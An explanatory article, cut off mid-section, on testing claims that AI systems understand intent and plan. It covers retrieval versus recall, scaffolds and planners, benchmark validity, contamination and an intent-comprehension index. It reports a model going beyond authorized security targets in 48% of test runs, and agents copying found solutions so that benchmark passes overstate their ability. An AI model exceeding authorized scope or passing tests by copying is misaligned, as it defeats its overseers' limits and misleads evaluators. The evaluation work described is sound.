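# Do AI systems understand intentions and plan? How to test the claim that they have moved beyond retrieval

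## What is claimed and how the systems work

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It answers a question by producing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on such a model, in November 2022, and companies have since put language models into search engines, office software and programming tools. Many of these companies now say that their newest products understand what a user wants, reason in steps and plan, whereas older software only looked things up.

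Researchers disagree about how much of that description is true. They disagree partly about facts that experiments can settle, such as how often a model's plans work. They also use "retrieve", "understand" and "plan" in different senses, so a company and its critic can both be right.

### The claim in its proponents' words

Jakob Nielsen, a specialist in software usability, made an early version of the claim six months after ChatGPT appeared. Nielsen (2023), in *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years*, divided the history of computing by how people tell computers what to do. From about 1945 they submitted a complete workflow, often as a deck of punched cards, and often collected the result the next morning. From about 1964 they gave one command at a time, by typing or clicking on icons, and looked at what each one did. Generative AI introduced "intent-based outcome specification", in which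 the user states the result and leaves the steps to the machine. Nielsen's example was a pulp science-fiction cover showing a cowboy in a space suit under two red moons. Bing Image Creator returned four candidates in a few seconds, though Nielsen was not happy with the space suits. Making such an image in Photoshop in 2021 would have taken hundreds of commands.

This is a claim about who specifies the steps. It can be true even of a machine that is bad at working out what people want, and Nielsen had doubts about how well machines did this. The tools of 2023 had "deep-rooted usability problems", and a new occupation, the prompt engineer, existed to get around them. Users also have trouble correcting a result when they cannot see how it was produced.

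In a 2026 follow-up, *Intent by Discovery*, Nielsen expects more of the system, which "must now interpret the goal, choose subgoals, schedule actions", as well as obtain permissions and handle exceptions. This is planning in a fairly full sense, but Nielsen is describing a requirement, as advice to designers, and gives no measurements of how well current systems meet it.

Google announced products based on this idea at its developer conference on May 19, 2026. Its announcement, *A new era for AI Search*, presents Search as a place where users create and manage agents, with a new search box "designed to anticipate your intent". "Information agents" run in the background and scan news sites, blogs, social posts and live data. For example, a user looking for an apartment lists every requirement once, and the agent notifies them when a listing fits. In the booking example, a group of six wants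 to sing karaoke in a room of its own on a Friday and still be able to order food late in the evening. Search collects the prices and open slots. AI Mode, the conversational part of Search, had passed a billion monthly users by then, and Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash its default model.

Some of this has since changed. *Google Rolls Out AI Mode Information Agents To Ultra Subscribers* (Southern, 2026) reported in June that the agents had reached Ultra subscribers, with a wider release to follow. By November, Google was giving Pro subscribers the newer Gemini 4 Carbon in AI Mode. According to *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* (Schwartz, 2026), the company also stopped displaying the model's name at the top of the page, which makes it harder to tell which model produced an answer. *Google Search to become personal knowledge agent in 2027* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a roadmap under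 which Search would learn a user's interests and subscriptions and eventually act on the user's behalf.

OpenAI makes its claims about the model itself. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) says that the model "understands what you're trying to do faster" and that users can give it a messy task and "trust it to plan, use tools, check its work". The September announcement of its successor, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims "substantial improvements in understanding user intent". OpenAI says Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome.

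The announcement reports a test result alongside its claim about intent. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible security tasks and recorded whether they went outside the authorized target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. That is a large change in whether a model respects limits, but respecting limits is only part of what a user wants. A model could score perfectly on this test and still misread a request, for example by booking the wrong weekend.

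Ryen White of Microsoft Research wrote in *Answer Engines Redefine Search* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2025) that search engines were turning into "answer engines" and would next become "action engines", agents that do all or part of a task for the user. In his account, search used to map queries to documents and now translates intentions into decisions and actions. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) goes further and calls the language model "the central reasoning and planning unit" of agents that work on websites. It also criticizes most studies of such agents for recording only whether the task succeeded, which doesn't show how much planning went into a success.

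### Two meanings of "retrieval"

When someone says that AI has moved beyond retrieval, the word can refer to two quite different processes.

In document retrieval, a program finds existing documents or passages that match a query. Web search and email search both do this.

The other happens inside a language model and uses no documents when the model answers. During training, developers adjust the network's weights, which are billions of numbers, until its predictions fit an enormous amount of text. The weights don't store this text in readable form, but the model may still reproduce a passage word for word if it occurred often enough in training. It may also produce a common type of text, such as a city itinerary, with the details changed. This reproduction or adaptation of training material is recall, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls "approximate retrieval".

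A system can do less document retrieval without relying any less on recall of its training text, and vice versa. A language model cut off from the internet retrieves no documents, but it can still list the sights of Chicago, and it may recall every item. A product that shows fewer links than it used to may therefore rely on remembered text as much as before, or more. Conversely, an agent could fetch forty pages and combine them into a schedule that none of them contains and that nobody had written down before.

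Document retrieval is still in use. Google explains in its guide for website owners that the AI features of Search use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the ordinary ranking systems fetch current pages from the Search index and the model writes its answer from them. A page missing from the index cannot appear in the AI features.

Fetching may even have grown. Toshit Panigrahi told Communications of the ACM that Google might crawl a publisher's articles 1,000 times a day, while AI applications could access the same articles tens of thousands of times. Panigrahi runs TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, so he has an interest in the figure. People now do a smaller share of the reading. The article also cites a Pew Research Center study in which 1% of Google users who saw an AI summary clicked a link inside it.

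The purpose of retrieval has also changed. Ten ranked links suit a person with limited patience, but a language model can take in hundreds of documents, and White suggests that it may not need them ranked. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) describes the design of one AI search system, which aims to gather a comprehensive set of documents for the model to consult, using several queries and possibly several rounds. Agents therefore still rely on document retrieval, and a claim that they have left it behind is wrong. The claim about recall is much harder to check and is the subject of most of the scientific dispute.

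### Intent, plan and reasoning

Nielsen gives "Plan my Chicago trip" as an example of a request that leaves too much out. A slightly more detailed version is "Plan a weekend in Chicago for two, from Detroit, for under $600."

Intent is what the user wants to achieve with a request, as distinct from its wording. The couple could type the same sentence whether they want a rest or are visiting a daughter at college. Nielsen breaks a usable intent into the desired outcome, the constraints, and a "delegation boundary" (what the system may do without asking). The Chicago request gives an outcome and one firm constraint, but it leaves out the date and whether the system may buy tickets or should only suggest them. It is therefore underspecified, meaning that it omits information needed to do what the user wants.

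A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. For a weekend trip, the starting state might be two people in Detroit on a Friday with $600, and the goal might be for them to be home on Sunday night, having spent the weekend in Chicago and no more than $600. Even a good list of ten things to see in Chicago is not a plan in this sense, because it does not lead from the starting state to the goal. Each action in a plan also has to be possible in the state that the earlier ones leave behind. Someone who finishes work at six cannot take a five o'clock train, and money spent on the hotel cannot also pay for dinner.

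Reasoning means working out intermediate results and using them to reach the answer. A system that subtracts the train fare from the budget before choosing a hotel is doing a little reasoning, while one that quotes a blog post saying Chicago is affordable in February is not.

### One request through four systems

A **keyword search engine** matches the words of the request against a prebuilt index of web pages, ranks the pages and returns links. It generates no text of its own, and it treats "$600" as another string to match without checking whether the trip fits the budget. *Advancing the Search Frontier with AI Agents* (White, 2024) draws this kind of task as a tree, using a vacation in Paris as the example. The overall goal is at the top, subtasks are below it, and single actions such as queries and clicks are at the bottom. A traditional engine receives only the bottom layer, so the couple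 have to break the trip into queries such as "Detroit Chicago train fare" and "cheap hotel Chicago Loop", read the results and add up the costs themselves.

Comparing AI systems with pure keyword matching understates what search can now do. Google states that its systems can recognize a page as relevant even when its main content does not exactly match the query. Handling a rephrased question is therefore little evidence that a product does more than ordinary search.

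**A plain language model.** This model has no internet connection or other tools, and its developers have trained it to follow instructions. It turns the request into tokens. It then computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats these steps. The result is an itinerary with a train on Friday evening, a hotel near the river, the Art Institute on Saturday and a total cost of about $580.

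The model generated that entire answer without looking anything up. The hotel's price comes from patterns in the training text, so it may be two years old, and the hotel may have closed. No separate step checks the total against the items above it. The total may well be right, since current models usually get sums this small right, but the procedure does not guarantee it. A reader also cannot tell from the answer whether the model composed the itinerary for this couple or adapted one that appeared many times in its training text.

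A **reasoning model** is a language model with further training that leads it to write intermediate text, called the chain of thought, before it answers. The machine-learning writer Raschka describes the usual method as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and the training makes the kinds of output that led to correct results more likely. GPT-6 Astra is a reasoning model.

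For the Chicago request, the chain of thought might run as follows (the prices are invented). Return train tickets for two cost $160, two nights in a hotel at $190 a night cost $380, and food costs $150. The total is $690, which is too much, but a hotel at $140 a night would bring it down to $590. The text now contains a comparison with the budget and a revision, neither of which the plain model had to write down. But the model has only compared its own figures with one another. It has not looked up any prices, and the plan will fail if no room is available at $140.

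The chain of thought also omits part of the computation, because every model does a great deal of work inside the network between one token and the next that is not written out. Researchers have doubts about how faithfully the chain of thought reflects what produced the answer. Raschka discusses a press report, which OpenAI has not confirmed, that Astra runs its internal representations through the same layers more than once, which would add to the computation that is not written out.

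**The same model inside a search product.** Millions of people daily use a search product that is an intermediate step toward the fourth system. The model generates several related queries from one question, and the search engine runs them at the same time. Google calls this technique query fan-out. In Google's example, someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model might also search for the best weedkillers, ways to clear weeds without chemicals and advice on keeping them from coming back. The Chicago request might become queries about fares, cheap hotels and free museums.

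The engine then fetches pages for each query, ordinary software adds the relevant text to the model's input, and the model writes an answer with links. Much of the splitting the couple once did by hand now happens automatically. White describes a version in which the model produces its internal queries iteratively. This matters for planning because a later query can then depend on earlier results, which is impossible when all the queries go out at once. If the fares turn out to be high, for example, the next search can look for a cheaper hotel.

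An **agent** is a model that runs in a loop, choosing actions, using tools and receiving the results. The ordinary software around the model is the scaffold, which many developers call a harness. It holds the search tools, the memory, any checking programs and the rules for retrying after an error. Google calls its own harness "the invisible framework for Gemini to perform real-world tasks" in *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026).

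The model in this arrangement still only produces output. To look up a fare, it writes a request in a set format that names a tool and gives the search details. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. OpenAI's documentation for developers using GPT-6 states, "Your application still executes the tool and manages pending work." Where a website offers no direct connection for programs, the scaffold can supply screenshots instead. The model predicts a click or a keystroke, and the scaffold carries it out and returns a new screenshot.

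The agent searches for trains and finds the $160 fare. It opens a hotel site and learns that the $140 room costs $175 on that weekend, which raises the total to $660. It searches again and finds a bus for $90 return, which brings the total back to $590. This time the figures come from live pages, and the agent has changed its plan because of what it found. Mistakes in early steps are risky because later steps build on them. According to *SmartSearch* (2026), a paper on training search agents, a poor query partway through can derail the entire run.

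The system runs checks only if the model calls for them or the scaffold requires them. A developer can add a calculator, or a rule that rejects any itinerary over budget. The developer can also hand the planning to a classical planner, a search program that finds plans from a formal description of states and actions without any language model. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* mentions LLM+P, which combines a language model with such a planner. The couple could not tell from a good itinerary whether the language model, the planner or the budget rule was responsible for its quality.

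The next step is payment. Google's booking feature collects prices and availability in Search and gives the user direct links, but the final booking is made on the partner company's site (PPC Land, 2026). Other agents can fill in the form and submit it themselves. Whether they should for this couple depends on the delegation boundary, which the request did not specify.

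## Stating the claim so that a test can refute it

Suppose a company advertises that its assistant for arranging weekend trips "understands what you want and plans your trip". No test can refute that claim as it stands. If the assistant books the wrong weekend, the company can answer that the assistant understood the request but made a slip. If it produces a good itinerary for Chicago, a critic can answer that it copied an existing one. Neither has specified what result would change their mind, so they can keep arguing indefinitely.

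To make the claim testable, we can replace it with narrower statements, each of which could be false even if the others are true. Some concern only behaviour, meaning the system's inputs and outputs. For example, anyone with access to the product can check the statement "The itinerary fits the budget and the train times."

Other claims concern mechanism, or how the model arrives at its output. One example is the claim that the model works out an itinerary for this couple instead of adapting one from its training text. Either process could produce a good Chicago itinerary, so a tester needs trips on which the two would give different results, or a way to look inside the network.

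The remaining statements are about the product, meaning the model and its scaffold together. They cover what the product does for customers and which of its parts is responsible for the results.

Before running the test, the tester writes down the tasks, a baseline for comparison, a criterion for success and the result that would count against the claim. The baseline is easy to forget. An assistant that keeps 90% of trips within budget is unimpressive if always choosing the cheapest bus and room would keep 95% within budget.

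For the trip assistant, the list might look like this. The thresholds are only illustrations, and a cautious buyer could choose stricter ones.

| Statement | Tasks | Comparison | Success | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: it responds to the travellers' purpose | 50 trips, each with two purposes (a rest, a visit to a daughter) and two wordings | A change of purpose against a change of wording | The plan changes with the purpose and stays the same under rewording | Rewording alters the plan as much as a new purpose does |
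| Behaviour: it notices what a request leaves out | 50 requests without a date or without permission to buy | The same requests in full | It asks before spending money | It buys tickets for a date that nobody gave |
| Behaviour: its plans work | 100 trips with timetables and prices that the tester invents | A simple rule: cheapest fare, cheapest room | At least 90 plans are possible and within budget, and at least ten more than under the rule | It does no better than the rule |
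| Mechanism: it composes plans and does not just recall them | The same 100 trips with unfamiliar place names | The versions with familiar names | The success rate falls by less than ten points | The success rate collapses |
| Mechanism: its written reasoning steers the plan | 50 runs in which the tester alters a fare in the chain of thought | The unaltered runs | The plan changes to suit the new fare | The same plan comes out |
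| Product: the language model does the planning | The same 100 trips | The product with and without its classical planner and budget checker | The success rate falls by less than ten points | The success rate falls to that of the simple rule |
| Product: it helps customers | Real trips by 200 customers | Similar customers with an ordinary search engine | More of them end up with a trip they are happy to take, in less time | They do no better, or they cancel more bookings |

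A product can pass some rows and fail others. An assistant built around a classical planner could produce working plans nearly every time, yet fail the row about the language model because the model can't produce them without the planner. The advertisement would then be true only of the product as a whole. An assistant could also plan flawlessly for the wrong purpose and send the couple to a spa hotel an hour from their daughter's college.

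### Names that assume the conclusion

Such a list is harder to write when product descriptions name the parts of a system after the abilities in dispute. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to researchers who gave their programs and data structures names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", which he called "wishful mnemonics". In a passage reprinted in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, he wrote that a researcher who does this is "merely begging the question" and may mislead a lot of people, especially the researcher. McDermott proposed renaming the part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

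The same exercise works on the trip assistant. Suppose the company's diagram shows an "intent engine" that feeds a "planner". With neutral names, the intent engine becomes component A, which takes the couple's sentence and returns a form with fields for the destination, date, number of people and budget. The planner becomes component B, which takes the form and returns a list of bookings.

The old names had hidden several questions. What does A do with "we're visiting our daughter", for which the form has no field? Does B ever drop a hotel because the train fare used up the budget? B could be a template that always puts a museum on Saturday and brunch on Sunday, and the diagram would still label it a planner. Likewise, the phrase "central reasoning and planning unit", from the 2026 framework for web agents, assigns the model a role without showing that the model performs it.

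Academic prototypes also have names that suggest thinking. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with components called DeepThinkPDDL and DeepThinkConstraints. Both are language-model calls with a prewritten prompt. DeepThinkConstraints, for example, compares the constraints in the user's request with those in a formal description of the problem. This may well be useful, but a reader has to judge that from test results rather than from the name.

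The same objection applies to "reasoning model" and "chain of thought," as the Quanta article notes. These labels are now established, and they do no harm as long as nobody cites them as evidence.

### Construct validity

Tests can have wishful names too. A benchmark (a set of tasks with a scoring rule) may have "planning" in its title but mostly measure something else. Psychologists have worried about this for decades because they cannot observe personality traits directly and have to rely on questionnaires. They say a test has construct validity if it measures the ability or trait it is supposed to measure. For AI, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define construct validity as how well a benchmark score supports claims about the phenomenon it is meant to measure.

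Bean and colleagues worked with a team of 29 experts to review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In 61% of cases, the ability being measured was a composite of several others. For example, one benchmark of "agentic capabilities" requires intent recognition, alignment and well-formed output. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such components separately, which is good advice for anyone assessing the claim that a product "understands intent and plans".

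Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as their worked example. It is a popular set of grade-school word problems that its creators described as useful for probing informal reasoning. Solving a problem requires a model to understand the text, work out the steps and do the arithmetic. A wrong answer can come from any of these, so a score alone doesn't show which one is weak. Models also do significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because some of the originals were in their training data. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but they are more cautious about extending the result to logical reasoning.

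Tests of trip planning can have similar flaws. Natural Plan, a Google benchmark, includes tasks that ask the model to arrange visits to several cities. La Malfa and colleagues inspected its answer key after GPT models did badly. The key counts a travel day as a day spent in both cities, but GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only for the city of departure and lost marks. Either convention could be reasonable, and the choice between them has little to do with the ability to plan. Some of the calendar problems also had several valid solutions, but the key listed only one. La Malfa and colleagues also think the benchmark is closer to constraint satisfaction, which means finding values that meet a set of conditions (such as a time when everyone is free), than to planning a long sequence of actions.

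More benchmarks do not automatically solve the problem. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on any particular test. Combining many tests should give a better estimate of that ability, but Kearns found that the standard statistical methods tend to extract a factor that mostly tracks the size of the model. A vendor's average over ten "planning" benchmarks could also mostly track model size.

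Agents are harder to evaluate because there is more to score. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) separates three questions that a single success rate combines: whether the agent handled the task, whether it respected the policy, and whether it made the right decision about committing to an action. A trip assistant that buys a perfect but nonrefundable package for a couple who wanted suggestions handles the task well but makes the wrong decision about committing. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that a score of 82% does not mean the agent has 82% of the intended capability, because nobody has established how to convert one into the other. A scoring rubric in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) was written for another subject, but one of its requirements applies directly here: a study should test explanations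 such as memorization and pattern matching and either rule them out or address them.

### Finding which part does the work

Even a valid test of the whole product doesn't show which part produced the score. To find out, a tester can change one part and keep everything else the same. For example, the tester can keep the model and replace the search tool, remove all the tools, or switch off the program that checks the results. The tester can also keep the scaffold and replace the model.

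Search tools are awkward to test on the live web, because pages change and commercial search engines do not reveal how they rank them. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed collection of documents instead. Its questions come from BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find online. OpenAI's o3 model looked for web pages that supported each answer, and 14 student annotators spent over 400 hours checking and supplementing what it found. The benchmark contains 830 questions and 100,195 documents, including many that look relevant but do not help. Every agent searches the same documents, so the tester can change the retriever (the program that finds documents for a query) without changing anything else.

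Chen and colleagues compared BM25, which matches words, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network that represents queries and documents as vectors and compares those. Switching from BM25 to Qwen3-Embedding-8B raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1%, with slightly fewer searches, and GPT-4.1's from 14.6% to 35.4%. When they gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents at once, so that it didn't need to search, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. Most of its failures with BM25 therefore came from not finding the documents.

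The model still matters. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B as the retriever for both, GPT-5 scored 70.1% and the open model Qwen3-32B scored 10.4%. But when Qwen3-32B received all the evidence, it scored 83.3%, only about ten points behind GPT-4.1. It could answer most questions when given the documents, but it made only about one search per question to find them, while GPT-5 made almost 22.

Chen and colleagues also varied the reasoning setting of gpt-oss-20B while keeping the same retriever. The model made about two searches per question and scored 13.4% at the low setting, and made about 24 and scored 34.6% at the high setting. Deciding what to look for next, and whether to continue, is a modest form of planning, and the difference here comes from the model and its settings.

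The models in that study date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current products. The method is still in use. *CORE* (2026) tests search agents on the same 830 questions and documents, and on two newer fixed collections, one with about six million Wikipedia articles. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) changes the search tool more drastically by removing the index and letting the agent search the documents with terminal commands.

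La Malfa and colleagues did the corresponding experiment for planning. Their study first appeared in December 2025, and a later revision added results for GPT-5.4. The system relies on the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard formal language for planning problems. A PDDL description lists the starting state, the goal, and the possible actions, including what each action requires and changes.

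A language model translates the user's request into PDDL, and a classical planner searches for a plan. A validator program then checks the formal description and the plan and reports any errors. The language model uses the report to choose a repair component, which may fix the syntax or look for a missing constraint. The system allows up to four rounds of this. Finally, a language model turns the plan into ordinary English.

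La Malfa and colleagues compared this scaffold with the same model answering on its own. The first four tasks below come from PlanBench, a set of classic planning problems such as moving packages between cities. Some of the problems use disguised names. The other three tasks come from Natural Plan. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over three runs of 50 problems.

| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with scaffold | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with scaffold |
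|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Obfuscated deceptive logistics | 7.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| Calendar scheduling | 82.9 | 85.3 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Meeting planning | 85.3 | 81.3 | 84.4 | 84.0 |
| Trip planning | 5.3 | 3.3 | 98.4 | 98.0 |

On PlanBench, the scaffold raised GPT-5.4's average from 28% to almost 98% and left Gemini 3 Flash's unchanged. In the GPT-5.4 system, the classical planner found the plans, and the perfect scores are evidence that GPT-5.4 can describe a problem correctly in PDDL. Gemini 3 Flash solved nearly every problem without the scaffold. A company that built a product on this scaffold could truthfully say "our system plans" with either model, but the experiment would support "our language model plans" only for Gemini 3 Flash.

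The low scores for GPT-5.4 without the scaffold may understate its ability. GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model, averaged 76.6% on the same four tasks, also without the scaffold. It is more likely that GPT-5.4 did little or no reasoning before it answered than that it is so much worse, though the paper's main text does not give its reasoning setting. With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 might have needed the scaffold much less.

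The scoring is also noisy. When GPT-5-mini, the judge, graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the success rate on one task varied by 12 points. Differences of two or four points on Natural Plan are therefore too small to distinguish from noise, but the gains on PlanBench are too large for noise to plausibly explain. The dispute over travel days is probably a large part of the reason for the 5.3% on trip planning.

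A scaffold can also lower a model's score. La Malfa and colleagues tested models on long versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. With the scaffold, GPT-5 improved from 34% to 40%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 78% to 20% and Gemini 3 Flash from 76% to 68%. Presumably the Gemini models could often solve the puzzle directly and made mistakes when they had to write it out in PDDL first.

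Removing a single component can be informative even when it shows only that the component saves work without making the plans better. The system includes a "dynamic agent", which has no fixed job and receives new instructions for each situation. Without it, success rates hardly changed, but the system needed more repair steps. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on Natural Plan, the average number of steps rose from 3.2 to 4, the maximum allowed.

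The comparison between model and scaffold is cruder, because the scaffold adds the planner, the validator and the repair components all at once. To measure the planner's contribution, researchers would have to let GPT-5.4 write its own plans and give it the validator's error reports. If it then came close to 100%, the checking would explain the improvement.

### Answers found online during a test

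With a fixed collection, the tester can also make sure that the answer key isn't in it. An agent on the open web may come across the answers. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this on six sets of medical questions, mainly with Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent whose searches and page visits they could inspect. They distinguished pages that reveal only which benchmark a question belongs to, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that contain both the question and the answer.

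Only the pages with answers helped consistently. On the MedMCQA questions, the agent's provisional answer was right 19% of the time before it reached such a page and 79% of the time just after. In one case the agent found the answer on the homework site Chegg and abandoned its own reasoning. The agent retrieved answers for nearly a quarter of the MedMCQA questions, but the effect on overall scores was smaller. Wang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4% on biology and chemistry questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam.

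In another test, Gemini Deep Research answered 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so search added only two points, even though the agent visited a page with both the question and the answer for 60 of the questions. This is a good reason to test an agent with and without search before accusing it of copying. The 97% doesn't prove that the model reasoned, because the questions have been public for years and it may have seen them in training.

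In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a score supports a claim about an ability only if success on the test requires that ability. They audited 2,385 agent runs on 15 benchmarks. On Frontier Science, which is meant to test whether an agent can derive a scientific result, they judged 65% of GPT-5.5's passing runs and 70% of Kimi K2.6's to be misleading. In most of these, the agent had found the paper the question came from and copied the solution. Without access to the source, the score on the same tasks was lower by 0.447 on a scale from 0 to 1.

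The judge was a language model that missed 9 of 38 cases of copying in a check against human labels, so the true share may be higher. The problem depends heavily on how a test is set up, and five of the test sets had no misleading runs.

The agents that copied broke no rule, since they were using a search tool they had been given. Whether copying invalidates a result depends on the claim being tested. If the trip assistant finds a published itinerary that suits the couple perfectly, that supports the claim in the row about helping customers, but it is no evidence that the model composes plans.

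### When only the whole system matters

A company might reply that this doesn't matter in practice, because customers buy a working product and don't care whether the model, the planner or a web page was responsible. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI makes a similar argument about reasoning models, telling Quanta Magazine that discussing what they can do is "more interesting and more productive" than qualifying each success with how they did it. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute who often criticizes such claims, partly agrees. She accepts that AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, seems to work even though it relies on statistical associations that nobody understands.

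The reply is right for some purposes. The couple want a trip to Chicago for under $600, and they can check the dates and the total before they pay. If a classical planner found the cheaper bus, they are better off for it. The reply is also right for a travel agency that tests the complete product on the trips it sells and can verify each booking. If the company claims only that the product arranges such trips reliably, tests of the whole product are enough to decide whether the claim is true.

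A product's overall score is no longer enough once the product changes. Google replaced the model behind AI Mode for some subscribers within months, and the results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash show how much can depend on which model a scaffold uses. An agency that knows only the overall score has to repeat every test after such a change, while one that knows its assistant depends on the planner can let the vendor change the model as long as the new one still writes correct PDDL.

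A developer might read that a system combining GPT-5.4 with a planner solved 100% of logistics problems, and then license only GPT-5.4. Without the planner, the developer's system could solve closer to 49%.

An assistant that adapts familiar itineraries may plan a weekend in Chicago as well as one that works plans out, but there is little reason to expect them to do equally well on unusual requests, such as planning a trip when a rail strike closes the usual route. Mitchell's own reservation is about trust: "You want the right answer for the right reason", particularly when nobody can easily check the answer. A traveller will soon discover a wrong train time, but a flaw in a ten-year savings plan may go unnoticed for years.

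## Testing whether purpose or phrasing drives the answer

The first test on the trip assistant's list compares the effects of changing the travellers' purpose and changing their wording. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) turned this kind of comparison into a formal definition and a way of measuring it. They point out that one good answer can't show whether a model understands intent, because the model may only have continued a familiar wording in the usual way.

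### Exact and relaxed definitions

A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The definition therefore concerns the whole distribution of answers to a prompt. A model understands intent if it meets two conditions:

- **Consistency:** prompts with the same intent produce the same distribution of answers.
- **Sensitivity:** prompts with different intents produce different distributions.

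Hardly any real system could pass this exact version. A model that wrote "3" instead of "three" slightly more often after one wording than after another would fail, even though no user would care. The relaxed version, "sufficient intent comprehension", adds an evaluator who decides which prompts share an intent and gives each response a value. "Three" and "3" get the same value, and the two conditions apply only to the distributions of values.

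Another version adds a tolerance, ε. The distributions for two prompts with the same intent may differ by up to ε, and those for prompts with different intents must differ by more than ε.

Kunievsky and Evans use "intent" in an unusual sense, to mean what the user wants the model to say. A question about a coin toss and one about the sign of a random number share an intent if both should produce "1" half the time and "0" the other half. By this standard, the couple's reason for visiting Chicago matters only if it should change the answer.

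### Splitting the variance

Suppose a tester asks an assistant how many hours before a flight to arrive at the airport. There are two purposes (catching a domestic flight and catching an international one) and two phrasings of each question. The tester asks each version many times and gets these invented averages:

| Purpose | First phrasing | Second phrasing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic flight | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
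| International flight | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

The answers also vary when the tester repeats a question word for word. The variance within each phrasing is 0.04.

The overall average is 2.65 hours, and the average for each purpose differs from it by 0.55 hours, so the variance due to purpose is 0.55², or 0.3025. The two domestic phrasings each differ from the domestic average by 0.1 hours, which gives a variance of 0.01. The two international phrasings each differ from the international average by 0.2 hours, which gives 0.04. The variance due to phrasing is the average of these two variances, 0.025. Adding the variance from repetition, which is also 0.04, brings the total variance to 0.3675.

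Dividing each part by the total gives the three shares:

- **Intent sensitivity**, the share due to purpose, is 82%.
- **Articulation sensitivity**, the share due to phrasing when the purpose stays the same, is 7%.
- **Residual uncertainty**, the share left when both stay the same, is 11%.

Kunievsky and Evans also calculate the share of explainable variation that comes from purpose by dividing intent sensitivity by the sum of intent and articulation sensitivity. Here the share is 92%. Their Intent Comprehension Index is the harmonic mean of this share and intent sensitivity, so it is low if either is low. The flight assistant scores 0.87 out of 1.

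This measurement is less strict than the definition because it compares averages. Suppose one phrasing always produced 2.1 hours, and another produced 1 hour half the time and 3.2 hours the other half. The averages would match, so articulation sensitivity would be zero, but people who used the second phrasing would sometimes miss their flights. Kunievsky and Evans acknowledge that they use only means and variances, which they consider enough to capture the main risks in many applications.

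For answers that are categories, entropy, a measure of unpredictability, replaces variance. Intent sensitivity is then the mutual information between the intent and the answer, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In a test on loan decisions for 12 invented applicants, LLaMA 70B responded strongly to the applicant's circumstances, but some phrasings of the bank's instructions also shifted its decision about the same applicant.

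### The experiment and its results

For the main experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote 24 estimation questions in each of five domains: transportation, personal finance, health and nutrition, logistics, and social planning. Each question has a slot for one of 12 items, and each item counts as a separate intent. For example, one question asks how many kilocalories an adult burns in an hour of an activity such as walking, yoga or typing. Kunievsky and Evans chose estimates because plausible answers vary, and a question that always gets the same answer leaves no variance to split.

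GPT-4.1 paraphrased each question by translating it into one language, then another, then back into English. At least one of the two languages was Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, which differ greatly from English in structure. GPT-4.1 then checked whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning. An algorithm selected the ten paraphrases of each question, out of 500, that were least similar to one another.

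The researchers tested three of Meta's LLaMA models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and two of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 12 and 27 billion. They aimed for 25 answers from each model to every combination of question, item and paraphrase, and collected about 1.77 million in total.

Purpose explained about 20% of the variance in the answers of the two small LLaMA models and about 50% for the three larger models. Further increases in size helped unevenly. LLaMA 70B did only modestly better on the index than Gemma 12B, which is about a sixth of its size. LLaMA 70B had the highest intent sensitivity in health and transportation, but Gemma 27B had the highest in the other three domains.

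The larger models also reacted more to phrasing. Purpose accounted for a higher proportion of the explainable variation in the small models, but only because they reacted little to anything in the prompt. Three individual questions show how different the results can be:

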